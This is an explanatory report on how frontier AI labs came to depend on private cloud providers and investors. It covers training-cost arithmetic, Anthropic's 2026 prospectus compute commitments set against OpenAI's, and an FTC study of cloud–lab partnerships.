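# How private cloud providers, investors and former academics came to supply frontier AI, and what this means for public oversight

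## What frontier AI is made from, what it costs, and how it left the universities

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The few organisations that train models at or near that level are called frontier labs. In late 2025, the research group Epoch AI named five labs as the leaders in computing power: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. All five are companies or parts of companies, not universities or government agencies.

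Frontier AI left the universities fairly recently. Neural networks, the programs underlying all frontier models, learn from examples by adjusting a very large set of numbers. Universities did much of the work on them for most of the technology's history, and taxpayers paid for a good deal of it. As late as 2012, a professor and two graduate students could beat all competitors at image recognition with two graphics cards. The change since then matters for public oversight because a government that wants to inspect a frontier lab, regulate it or build a rival starts without the machines and usually with too few people who know how to use them.

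### Compute, money and researchers

Compute is computing power, measured in operations, chip-hours, megawatts or dollars, depending on the purpose. It comes from accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of AI, such as NVIDIA's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of them working as one machine. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. Such a data centre draws about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces, and servers account for 60% of its total cost of ownership.

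The labs get their money from venture capital, share offerings, loans, a parent company's profits and, increasingly, customers. Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used in the first nine months of 2026, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra. A year earlier, they had used $2 billion more than they brought in. Investors' money now goes more towards Anthropic's growth than its day-to-day costs.

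Frontier AI also needs researchers, who decide what to do with the chips. Most of them trained at universities. Much of what they know is never published, especially which ideas failed, and they take this knowledge with them when they move between labs.

Lists of the inputs to frontier AI often include data as well. Labs collect much of their data from the public web and buy or generate the rest, so a lab that runs short of data tends to spend more on compute or staff.

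### Independent companies and units of larger firms

OpenAI and Anthropic are independent companies. They raise money from outsiders and rent most of their compute from cloud providers, which own or lease data centres and sell computing time. Google DeepMind is a unit of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Meta Superintelligence Labs is a unit of Meta. Alphabet and Meta pay for these labs largely out of advertising profits and run their own data centres.

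A lab with this sort of independence still depends on its rivals. Anthropic's main cloud suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all hold shares in it, compete with it and buy its models. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic warned prospective shareholders that these suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs" and could learn about its plans from what it orders. The distinction between the two kinds of lab has also become less clear. Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, owns the frontier lab SpaceXAI and has agreed to rent Anthropic up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029.

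An AI developer with a rich parent company does not necessarily have more compute than its rivals. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025 (the H100, an NVIDIA accelerator from 2022, is used as a common unit). Its estimate for Google DeepMind ranges from around 1 million to 2.5 million, so either developer could have been ahead. Anthropic was almost certainly well behind OpenAI.

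The width of that range matters for oversight. The upper end of the public estimate for Google DeepMind is two and a half times the lower end, and outsiders cannot see how Google divides its accelerators among DeepMind, paying cloud customers and its other products. More is known about independent labs, which have to sign contracts with other companies and attract outside investors. OpenAI has disclosed the total power capacity of its data centres, which analysts can use to estimate its number of chips. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document US law requires before a public share sale, led to the publication of its compute expense to the nearest million dollars.

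### From public grants to company laboratories

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, developed the perceptron, an early neural network, in the late 1950s with money from the US Office of Naval Research. The same office helped pay for the 1986 paper in which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams, working in San Diego and at Carnegie Mellon, popularised backpropagation. This method, still used to train frontier AI, calculates how much each adjustable number in a network contributed to an error, so that the number can be changed to reduce it. Hinton moved to the University of Toronto in 1987. From 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which gets much of its budget from governments, supported a small neural-network programme directed by Hinton when most of the field had lost interest. Industry also contributed, notably through AT&T's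 Bell Labs, where Yann LeCun developed networks for reading handwritten digits that banks used on cheques in the 1990s.

In 2012 Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a network now known as AlexNet in the ImageNet contest, where programs had to sort photographs into a thousand categories. Fei-Fei Li's group, at Princeton and then Stanford, had assembled the photographs. Each program got five guesses per photograph. All five of AlexNet's guesses were wrong for 15.3% of the photographs, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Krizhevsky had trained it for five to six days, or less than 300 chip-hours, on two NVIDIA gaming cards that sold for about $500 each.

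The three Toronto researchers formed a start-up with no product. Google bought it in 2013 for a reported $44 million, and all three went to work there. The Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago, summarising a study of 42,000 AI researchers in US census records, treats that sale as the beginning of a broader move of AI research from universities to large technology firms. The sale is more useful as a marker of that move than as an explanation for it, since 48% of the researchers in the study already worked in industry in 2001.

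Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman had founded the company in London in 2010, after Hassabis and Legg met as researchers at University College London. DeepMind went on publishing in scientific journals, but Google's advertising business now paid for its computers and salaries. Companies soon produced many of the field's ideas too. "Attention Is All You Need", published in 2017 by a team almost entirely from Google, introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

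OpenAI began in December 2015, partly in response to this concentration. Its founders included Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and Sutskever, whom it hired away from Google. They set it up as a nonprofit so that its research would be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and backers pledged $1 billion.

OpenAI received much less than that, and later put its total donations at about $130 million. Meanwhile, frontier research was becoming more expensive. In May 2018 two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had been doubling every three to four months since 2012. OpenAI said it expected to need billions of dollars for cloud computing, AI supercomputers, and attracting and keeping talented people. To raise money from investors, it created a company under the nonprofit's control in March 2019.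 It capped investors' returns, with the earliest limited to 100 times their investment. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July and became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, on terms the two companies have since rewritten.

The later spending of every frontier lab supports OpenAI's claim about how much money was needed, though not its choice of company form. This evidence matters because an organisation that wants investors has an incentive to describe its need for them as unavoidable. Amodei left OpenAI with several colleagues and founded Anthropic in 2021 as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Anthropic took outside investment from the start, with a first round of $124 million.

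### What one training run costs

The Becker Friedman Institute attributes part of the shift to fixed costs that few universities can afford. Simple arithmetic is enough to estimate the largest of these costs.

The adjustable numbers in a network are its parameters. Training a language model means feeding it text in small pieces called tokens, each about three-quarters of an English word, and changing the parameters so that it predicts the next token a little better. For every token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition as the prediction is worked out, which makes two operations. Running backpropagation to find the corrections takes about twice as many again, so four more. Hence a rule of thumb and two steps that turn it into dollars:

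- training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens
- chip-hours = operations ÷ (operations per second each chip actually achieves × 3,600)
- cost = chip-hours × price per chip-hour

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens would take 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 4.8 × 10²⁵ operations. A chip that achieves 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need 1.2 × 10¹¹ seconds, which is about 33 million hours, or 3,800 years. At $2 an hour per chip, the run would cost about $67 million. With 20,000 chips, it would take about ten weeks.

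These numbers are realistic. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Meta reported that the training took roughly 31 million chip-hours.

The number of operations is fairly certain once the model's design is settled, but the other inputs to the cost estimate can vary a lot. An H100 can in principle perform about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. The example assumes that the chips do useful work at 40% of that speed, because they spend the rest of the time waiting for data from memory and from one another. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates costs for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, and assumes 15% to 35% of peak speed because the H800 chips in its calculation have slower connections. It uses prices between $1.50 and $3.00 an hour. With those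 ranges, the formula gives a cost of $58 million to $270 million for the same 4.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

The rule applies even less directly to newer methods. Many recent models send each token through only part of the network, so only the active parameters count. Labs also finish their models with reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task and the training favours those that succeed. Most of the computation goes into generating the attempts, which uses less of the chips' capacity, so each useful operation costs more. Denain and Wu assumed that chips run at 5% to 20% of their peak at this stage.

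*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier et al., 2024) is the standard historical study of how fast the price of a training run has grown. It covers 45 models that ranked among the top ten in training compute when they were released. The cost of each run is the energy it used plus a share of the hardware's price, based on how much of the hardware's working life the run used up. Epoch AI summarises the result as cost growth of 2.4-fold a year. Using cloud rental prices instead, as the formula above does, gives growth of 2.6-fold a year (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 3.2), but costs about twice as high. Cottier and colleagues expected the rental method to overestimate costs, since developers either own their hardware or negotiate private rates.

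Poleg's *The price of the frontier* tracks the cost of the most expensive known training run in Epoch AI's database up to July 2026. That cost has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023, to hundreds of millions of dollars. This is about a doubling each year, somewhat slower than the earlier trend. Part of the slowdown may not be real, because labs now publish less about how they train their models.

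### Why a lab's bill is so much larger

Most university departments cannot afford a few hundred million dollars, but a government or a large foundation could. However, paying for a single training run is not enough to produce a frontier model.

Before the final training run, a lab tests ideas at small and medium scale, generates synthetic training data, and trains models it never releases. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and that only 9.6% of it went into the final runs of released models. The figure was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, Chinese developers that had to publish accounts to sell shares in Hong Kong. At OpenAI's proportions, the $67 million run above would be part of about $700 million in research compute.

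Estimates for three companies, all with wide error bars, are not enough to show whether a company some way behind the leaders can copy what works and skip the exploring, though that seems reasonable to expect. MiniMax's higher share fits the idea, but it depends heavily on a guess about a single video model, without which it drops to about 12%. Z.ai's share doesn't fit. The finding that final runs are the smaller part of the spending looks much more reliable, because it holds for companies whose budgets differ more than twentyfold.

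Serving users requires computation in addition to training. Answering a question needs only the forward pass, which takes two operations per parameter per token, a third of the training figure. A model trained on 20 trillion tokens will therefore have used as many operations serving users as it did in training once it has processed 60 trillion tokens for them, and popular products process tokens very quickly.

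Epoch AI has split the spending of three companies into these categories. The Anthropic column relies on press reports from before the company's prospectus, but it looks about right, because it implies $6.8 billion of compute spending for 2025 and Sacra gives $4.4 billion for the first nine months.

| US$ million | Anthropic, 2025 (estimate) | MiniMax, Jan–Sep 2025 | Z.ai, Jan–Jun 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
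| Research compute | 4,100 (42%) | 142 (45%) | 183 (59%) |
| Compute for serving users | 2,700 (28%) | 38 (12%) | 9 (3%) |
| Staff | 2,900 (30%), including other costs | 48 (15%) | 72 (23%) |
| Other | included under staff | 86 (27%) | 48 (15%) |
| Total spending | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |

Staff used to account for a larger share of development cost, at least in the models that Cottier and colleagues examined most closely. For GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, they put research staff, including share awards, at 29% to 49% of the total and energy at 2% to 6%. The closest comparison in the table is staff cost as a share of staff plus research compute, which is 25% for MiniMax and 28% for Z.ai. Both figures are just below the old range, and they count all employees, not only researchers. This rough comparison suggests that spending on compute has grown faster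 than payroll, even with the high salaries AI researchers now earn.

Anthropic's accounts for 2026 show the split at a much larger scale. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Herrera and Kahn, 2026) reports that in the first half of the year Anthropic had revenue of $16.28 billion and a cost of revenue (the cost of serving its customers) of $2.4 billion, and spent another $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development. The widely read $9.7 billion figure cannot all be compute, because *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives a lower total for the company's entire compute bill over the same six months, and Sacra's figures imply the same total. The $9.7 billion is most likely everything Anthropic spent on research and development, including salaries and share awards.

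Even if the whole $2.4 billion was compute, about $6.5 billion of compute spending, nearly three-quarters of the total, went on something other than serving customers. Most of that was presumably research, though some may have gone on free users and Anthropic's own staff. The same subtraction for the first half of 2025 leaves about $1.3 billion, against $1.0 billion for serving customers. So while revenue rose fourteenfold, the balance of spending shifted towards building the next models rather than selling existing ones.

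OpenAI's accounts are less accessible. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, reports that OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025 and costs of $34 billion, close to half of which it paid to Microsoft. It relies on reporting by the journalist Ed Zitron that the Financial Times verified. According to the Epoch AI figures, OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute alone for 2026.

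Epoch AI calculated in November 2026 that Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, both faster than the cost of the largest single training run was growing. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023. In the third quarter of 2026, by Sacra's figures, it spent $9.863 billion, or about $107 million a day. All the donations OpenAI counted from its nonprofit years would cover more than one but less than two days of spending at that rate.

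The hourly price of compute contributed to Anthropic's third-quarter loss. Anthropic bought about half of the compute, $5.0 billion worth, under short-term commitments, and it told prospective shareholders that this costs significantly more than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. Anthropic also booked a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations, and would have shown a profit without it. But its revenue per dollar spent on compute still fell from $2.08 in the second quarter to $1.72 in the third.

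## How cloud providers sell computing power to AI labs

Anthropic paid extra for about half of its compute in the third quarter of 2026 because it bought that half on short-term contracts. To get a lower price, a lab has to commit for years, often to machines that haven't been built yet. The terms of these contracts determine who owns the machines and who loses money if demand for AI is lower than the lab expected.

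### From a building site to a working data centre

A provider first needs land, permits, a building, cooling, accelerator chips and a very large supply of electricity, which in many places takes the longest to arrange. Some providers develop the whole site themselves, while others rent a building from a developer and install the chips there.

AI labs often sign contracts for computing power before the data centre is finished. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that the company has to arrange capacity years before it knows how much revenue that capacity will bring in, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Signing early also helps the provider. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) points out that the tenant's promise to pay lets data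 centre owners finance their sites. Lenders are more comfortable funding an unfinished site when a fast-growing company has committed to twenty years of rent.

Providers deliver capacity in stages. TeraWulf, a former bitcoin miner, has leased roughly 401 megawatts at a Kentucky campus to Anthropic for twenty years and will deliver it across 2027 and 2028, according to capefearadvisors, which cites TeraWulf's filings. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts Anthropic's total capacity at 1.4 gigawatts in 2025, 5 in 2026, 9.5 in 2027 and more than 15 in 2028.

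The lab generally starts paying for a block of computing capacity when the provider hands it over. SpaceX, for example, began renting compute to Anthropic in May 2026 and charged a reduced fee in May and June while it was adding capacity, according to a passage from SpaceX's prospectus quoted by Willison (2026). A late block costs the provider revenue and may cost the lab more, since the lab has customers waiting. The Information's *The Attractive Economics Behind Anthropic Data Center Sprint* reports an analysis in which every server that Anthropic plugs in sooner "could be wildly profitable". Delays are common enough to matter. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) notes that Microsoft told investors in late October 2026 that some of the GPU capacity it rents from other companies was running late.

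### Who supplies the labs

Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the largest cloud providers, known as hyperscalers. They sold storage and computing to ordinary businesses long before the current demand for AI, and they can pay for new data centres with profits from their other businesses. Amazon and Google also design their own accelerators, so a lab that rents from them has to make its software work on their chips. Anthropic says it spent years building a system that spreads its work across chips from Amazon, Google, NVIDIA and AMD. Forlini reports that the system keeps costs down and makes Anthropic less dependent on any one supplier.

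Oracle, known mainly for database software, has a smaller cloud business and has committed much more of it to a single lab. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) lists about $300 billion in signed contracts for Oracle, all from OpenAI. Microsoft's total is about the same.

Neoclouds are newer companies, such as CoreWeave, Lambda and Nscale, that mainly rent out accelerators. They have fewer other businesses to fall back on, so they rely heavily on long contracts to raise money. Anthropic has deals with Lambda and Nscale, and OpenAI has one with CoreWeave.

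The cloud provider that signs the contract may not own the machines. Microsoft rents some of its GPUs, as its October warning showed. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for compute, even though Google has one of the largest fleets of accelerators in the world. Anyone trying to find out where a model was trained might therefore have to ask two or three companies.

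### Why labs rarely own their data centres

AI labs rent computing power mainly because building data centres takes so much money up front. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, the 15 gigawatts that Parekh expects Anthropic to have in 2028 would cost about $570 billion to build. Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026, less than a quarter of that sum. According to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), chips and other equipment account for around 80% of a data centre's cost, so a lab that owned only the land and the building would still need someone else to pay for most of it.

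Anthropic's capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips) was only $482 million in the first half of 2026. By the end of June, it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. Other companies hold the assets behind these leases on their balance sheets.

Labs also rent because it is faster than building. Hyperscalers already have sites, grid connections and people who know how to build, while a lab starting from nothing could be years behind by the time its first building opened. Renting leaves the provider with the risk that better chips will make its own outdated, although a lab that has committed to pay for five years takes on much of that risk.

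The disadvantage is that the provider adds a profit margin, which comes to a lot of money at Anthropic's size. The company has started a programme called Anthropic Direct, from which it expects "long-term economic advantages". Partners secure the land, power and buildings and manage the sites, and Anthropic leases the computing equipment for five years. Forlini puts the rent at $125.2 billion before interest. Tully says Anthropic will sometimes buy the chips itself and put them in data centres that other companies run.

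Even in this programme, Anthropic mostly avoids owning buildings. Macquarie (2026) announced in August that funds run by its asset management arm would join GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, in owning Theseus Infrastructure, a new company that will develop data centres and lease them to Anthropic. The investors pay for construction and Anthropic pays rent (Dina, 2026). A lab can therefore rent a site designed entirely for its own use.

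### What each form of contract obliges a lab to pay

Small customers usually rent cloud computing by the hour and can stop at any time. Providers charge a high price for this because the chips may sit idle afterwards. A lab that needs tens of thousands of connected accelerators also can't rely on getting them on demand.

With reserved capacity, the lab books a set number of chips for a set period at a lower price, and pays even when they are idle. Whether this saves money depends on how much of the time the lab will use them:

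- reserving is cheaper if share of time in use > reserved price ÷ short-term price

Suppose a chip costs $2 an hour if reserved and $3 an hour at short notice. Reserving is cheaper for a lab that uses the chip more than two-thirds of the time. Frontier labs reserve so much because they keep most of their chips busy around the clock. A chip shortage raises the short-notice price, which makes it worthwhile to reserve even chips that labs will use less often.

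Under a minimum-spend commitment, the customer pays for the compute it uses and, if the total falls short of an agreed minimum, also pays the difference, known as a true-up. Anthropic's contract with Amazon has a minimum of $110 billion over ten years, or an average of $11 billion a year. If the minimum were spread evenly and Anthropic used only $8 billion of compute in a year, it would owe Amazon another $3 billion, raising the price of that compute by 37.5%. The actual amount would depend on how the contract divides the minimum between years, and Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, notes that the true-up is subject to certain adjustments and exceptions.

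In a chip lease, the lab rents the hardware rather than a cloud service. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* describes a deal in which Anthropic committed to lease racks of Google's TPU chips for five years. AI XPV Platform, a company created only for this deal, borrows from investors, buys the racks, leases them to Anthropic, and uses the lease payments to repay the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders have a claim on the racks. Broadcom, which helps Google make the chips, backs most of the borrowing.

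Some contracts allow cancellation on notice, so the headline value is the most the lab could pay. Under the original May 2026 deals, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or about $45 billion, but either company could cancel with 90 days' notice. Three months' fees at the full rate come to $3.75 billion, one-twelfth of that total. Cape Fear Advisors makes the same point about Google's contract with SpaceX, nominally worth about $30 billion, which either side can end on 90 days' notice after December 2026.

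### Anthropic's commitments in its 2026 prospectus

Anthropic has used nearly all of these forms. It had to describe its largest contracts when it prepared to sell shares to the public, and it revised the numbers several times in the weeks before the sale. The minimums below come from its amendment of 2 November 2026.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only after a serious breach that Google fails to fix |
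| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only after a serious breach that Amazon fails to fix |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 | After an unfixed serious breach, or for any block that Microsoft has not delivered |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, after initial periods ending in January and March 2027 |
| Google and others, for later TPU capacity | An estimated $125–150 billion | Delivery from 2028 to 2031 | Amount depends on price, delivery and deployment |

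The three minimums add up to $276.2 billion. Sean calculates that they average about $34 billion a year: $16.5 billion for Google, $11.0 billion for Amazon and $6.7 billion for Microsoft. Anthropic must make these payments even if it turns out to need less compute.

The SpaceXAI deals give Anthropic much more freedom. Zinner reports that the payments will reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. That is about $37 billion a year, more than the average minimum for Google, Amazon and Microsoft combined. If demand fell in mid-2027, Anthropic could end these deals and cut a very large part of its bill within three months. But SpaceXAI, a rival lab that might want the chips for itself, can also give notice. Anthropic would then have 90 days to replace them, probably at short-term prices.

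### Why published totals range from $475 billion to $800 billion

Estimates of Anthropic's total commitments published in the days after its first filing in October vary widely, mostly because the writers counted different things.

The $475 billion reported by Herrera and Kahn covers cloud services. They say it includes "at least" $389.9 billion for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceXAI. "At least" is wrong because that figure adds the $120.5 billion maximum for SpaceXAI to the minimums for the other three companies in the October filing, when Google's was still $114.5 billion. Without the SpaceXAI deals, which Anthropic could cancel, the minimum was $269.4 billion.

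Forlini's total of $542–567 billion is the sum of $417 billion in agreements and the estimated $125–150 billion for later TPU capacity. Tully gets $630 billion by adding up seven contracts for cloud services and equipment leases. Herrera and Kahn get up to $750 billion when they include chip leases. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) estimates about $800 billion after a close reading of the whole document.

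Anthropic then published its own total, which was higher than any of these, at $895.4 billion in the 2 November amendment and $900.9 billion in the 10 November amendment. AIStockWire, whose own count is $671.5 billion, says Anthropic's total is higher because it includes commitments signed after 30 September and an estimated $451.2 billion in future payments on leases that had been signed but had not started by that date. AIStockWire keeps data-centre leases separate because a tenant often resells the space as cloud compute, so the same dollars could be counted twice. Some of these leases may also never take effect, since they depend on the landlord getting permits or financing.

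Anthropic left the estimate for later TPU capacity out of its table of obligations. The $900.9 billion probably excludes it too. If so, adding it would bring the largest possible total to more than $1 trillion.

The most useful figure for judging how much trouble Anthropic would be in if its sales fell is the value of its non-cancellable contracts, which AIStockWire puts at $441.7 billion. This agrees with Tully's estimate of 70% of $630 billion. Three minimum cloud-spending commitments account for $276.2 billion, and chip leases probably account for most of the rest. Another $218 billion in contracts is partly cancellable.

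Even Anthropic's documents are incomplete. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the prospectus with filings by Anthropic's suppliers and investors and finds a commitment of about $11.6 billion to Akamai, an internet infrastructure company that the prospectus never names. Anthropic also blacked out large parts of many of the commercial agreements it published, including prices per set of chips and units of capacity (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). US rules allow this for information that is not material to investors and that the company treats as confidential. Outsiders can see how much money Anthropic has promised Amazon, but not how much computing power it will get in return.

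### OpenAI's larger and less visible commitments

By AIStockWire's count, OpenAI has signed contracts worth $730.4 billion. The total counts every contract at face value and includes both maximum and minimum amounts. OpenAI has made no public filing, so the count relies on announcements and on documents from its suppliers.

| Supplier | Amount | Cancellation terms |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | About $300 billion | Undisclosed |
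| Microsoft | $250 billion | Undisclosed |
| Amazon | About $138 billion | Undisclosed |
| CoreWeave and Cerebras | $42.4 billion | Partly cancellable |

AIStockWire puts Amazon's contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic at $248 billion in total, and subtracting Anthropic's $110 billion gives $138 billion for OpenAI. Oracle's contract is part of Stargate, OpenAI's programme for building very large data centres. The Microsoft commitment dates from October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised itself and its relationship with Microsoft. Cerebras makes its own accelerators and sells computing time on them.

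The cancellation terms for $688 billion, or 94% of the total, are unknown, so OpenAI may be able to withdraw from much of it or almost none. Anthropic is the only buyer in AIStockWire's list with contracts marked non-cancellable, but it is also the lab that has had to explain its contracts to prospective shareholders. The list therefore does not show that Anthropic has accepted stricter terms than OpenAI.

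An analyst can separate Anthropic's minimum commitments from its maximums and estimate what it would still owe in a bad year. OpenAI's public total is larger, but analysts can't do this for most of it. The information about Anthropic became available because of a law that protects investors, and a lab that stays private can withhold the same facts.

### Fixed bills and customers who can leave

Anthropic's customers have promised it far less than it has promised its suppliers. About $13.1 billion of its $16.28 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, many of which can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. According to Herrera and Kahn, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of sales under contract but not yet delivered at the end of June. That is about 4% of its minimum commitments to the three hyperscalers.

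Fixed bills are an advantage when revenue is rising. Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure was roughly double its revenue in the first half of 2025, but only 55% of revenue in the first half of 2026. According to Zinner, Anthropic says this happened because revenue grew faster than the cost of the capacity it had committed to in advance.

The same effect works in reverse when revenue falls. Anthropic spent 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If that bill were entirely fixed and revenue fell by 30%, it would take 83 cents of each dollar and leave 17 cents for salaries and everything else. If Anthropic paid only for what it used, and its use fell in line with revenue, the bill would still take 58 cents. Its position is between these two cases, since it bought about half of its third-quarter compute under short-term commitments.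 As its long contracts begin, it should get cheaper compute but have less freedom to cut back.

A fall in prices could cause the same squeeze even if no customers left. Anthropic warned prospective shareholders that it might have to charge less per token. Its customers could then use as much compute as before, at the same cost to Anthropic, but bring in less revenue.

AI labs have good reason to sign compute contracts in advance, despite the risk of buying too much. According to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*, demand for Claude Code and Cowork surprised Anthropic in 2026, and the company had to look for capacity in a hurry. Its third-quarter loss came partly from the premium it paid for short-term compute. Its largest suppliers also want the chips for their own AI products, so a lab without a contract might find nothing to rent at any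 price. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that a lab that buys too little compute loses customers to competitors, while one that buys too much may not have the revenue to pay for it. He said that Anthropic plans around a scenario near the 10th percentile of growth, which it expects to exceed about nine times out of ten.

This is a sensible way to plan if the forecasts are good, but Anthropic estimates the probabilities itself. Amodei was also speaking before the company signed its present contracts with Google, Amazon and SpaceXAI. Nobody outside Anthropic can check whether its current, much larger commitments still pass the test.

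Anthropic has $70.7 billion in payments due in the 12 months after September 2026. This is slightly more than a year of revenue at its third-quarter rate of $17.0 billion a quarter. But even before it sold any shares to the public, it had nearly twice the amount due in cash and short-term investments, so it could probably get through one bad year.

The following years look harder. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of its commitments before the end of 2030. If this includes the first year's $70.7 billion, the rest comes to about $117 billion a year from October 2027. Anthropic would need about 1.7 times its third-quarter revenue just to cover these commitments, before paying staff. Rijo reports that its quarterly revenue grew twelvefold in the year to September 2026, so a 70% increase is modest by comparison. But Anthropic would have to sustain that higher revenue for years, while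 competitors release new models that give its customers reasons to switch.

Almost all of the rest, about $449 billion, falls between 2031 and 2045. Some of Anthropic's power agreements run for 20 years, four times as long as its chip leases, according to Global Data Center Hub. By the mid-2030s, Anthropic could be paying for electricity at sites whose original chips went out of use years earlier. It could install new chips, at further cost, if demand still justified them.

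Anthropic has tried to reduce the mismatch by offering business customers lower token prices if they sign multi-year contracts with minimum spends of their own. This passes some of the risk to the customers, who have to guess how much AI they will need. So far the contracted sales total $10.8 billion, which is small compared with the bills they have to cover.

The providers also carry some of the risk. A minimum-spend commitment entitles them to payment, but Zinner notes that it doesn't guarantee Anthropic will have the money when a payment is due. OpenAI and Anthropic account for 89% of the $1.57 trillion of signed contracts that AIStockWire tracks. If either lab ran short of cash, its suppliers would have to choose between accepting less money and pushing one of their largest customers towards bankruptcy. Few other buyers could take over that much capacity.

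## What cloud providers receive in return

Amazon, Google and Microsoft receive more than money for supplying OpenAI and Anthropic with cloud services. They own shares in labs they supply, and their contracts have given them part of the labs' revenue, advance notice of some decisions and access to technology the labs keep secret. The public knows about these terms mainly from a US government study of contracts signed before late 2024 and from announcements by Microsoft and OpenAI, which have rewritten their agreement several times since.

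### A government study of three partnerships

In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, to hand over documents about their partnerships. It did so under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which allows it to demand information for a study without pursuing a case against anyone. The resulting staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic.

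The companies supplied contracts, internal analyses and papers for senior managers up to September 2024, so the study is better evidence of what they agreed and why than press reports are. But the staff didn't collect evidence from rivals or analyse the market as a whole, and they made no finding that anyone had broken the law. They also had to protect trade secrets, so many findings concern "at least one" unnamed partnership, and readers can't tell whether the strictest terms all come from a single contract.

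FTC commissioner Melissa Holyoak supported most of the study but dissented from its section on possible effects on competition. She disagreed mainly with its account of what the partnerships' terms might lead to, rather than its description of the terms. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, Holyoak (2025) wrote that the study gave the public a more detailed picture of the partnerships than it had before, and left "no doubt" that the three providers play a significant role in how AI markets develop. She also suggested examining whether contracts between such companies could restrict free speech. Commissioner Andrew Ferguson, who became the FTC's chairman three days later, joined her statement.

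### Shares, revenue and influence

By the time of the study, Microsoft had invested a reported $13.75 billion in OpenAI, and Anthropic had received $8 billion from Amazon and $2.55 billion from Google. In return, the three companies received shares or rights to future profits, which become more valuable if the lab does.

The providers also receive part of the labs' revenue. According to press reports, this can include revenue from customers who buy directly from the lab. FTC staff confirmed from internal documents that more than one partnership included revenue sharing. Unlike a right to profits, a revenue share pays out even while a lab is losing money.

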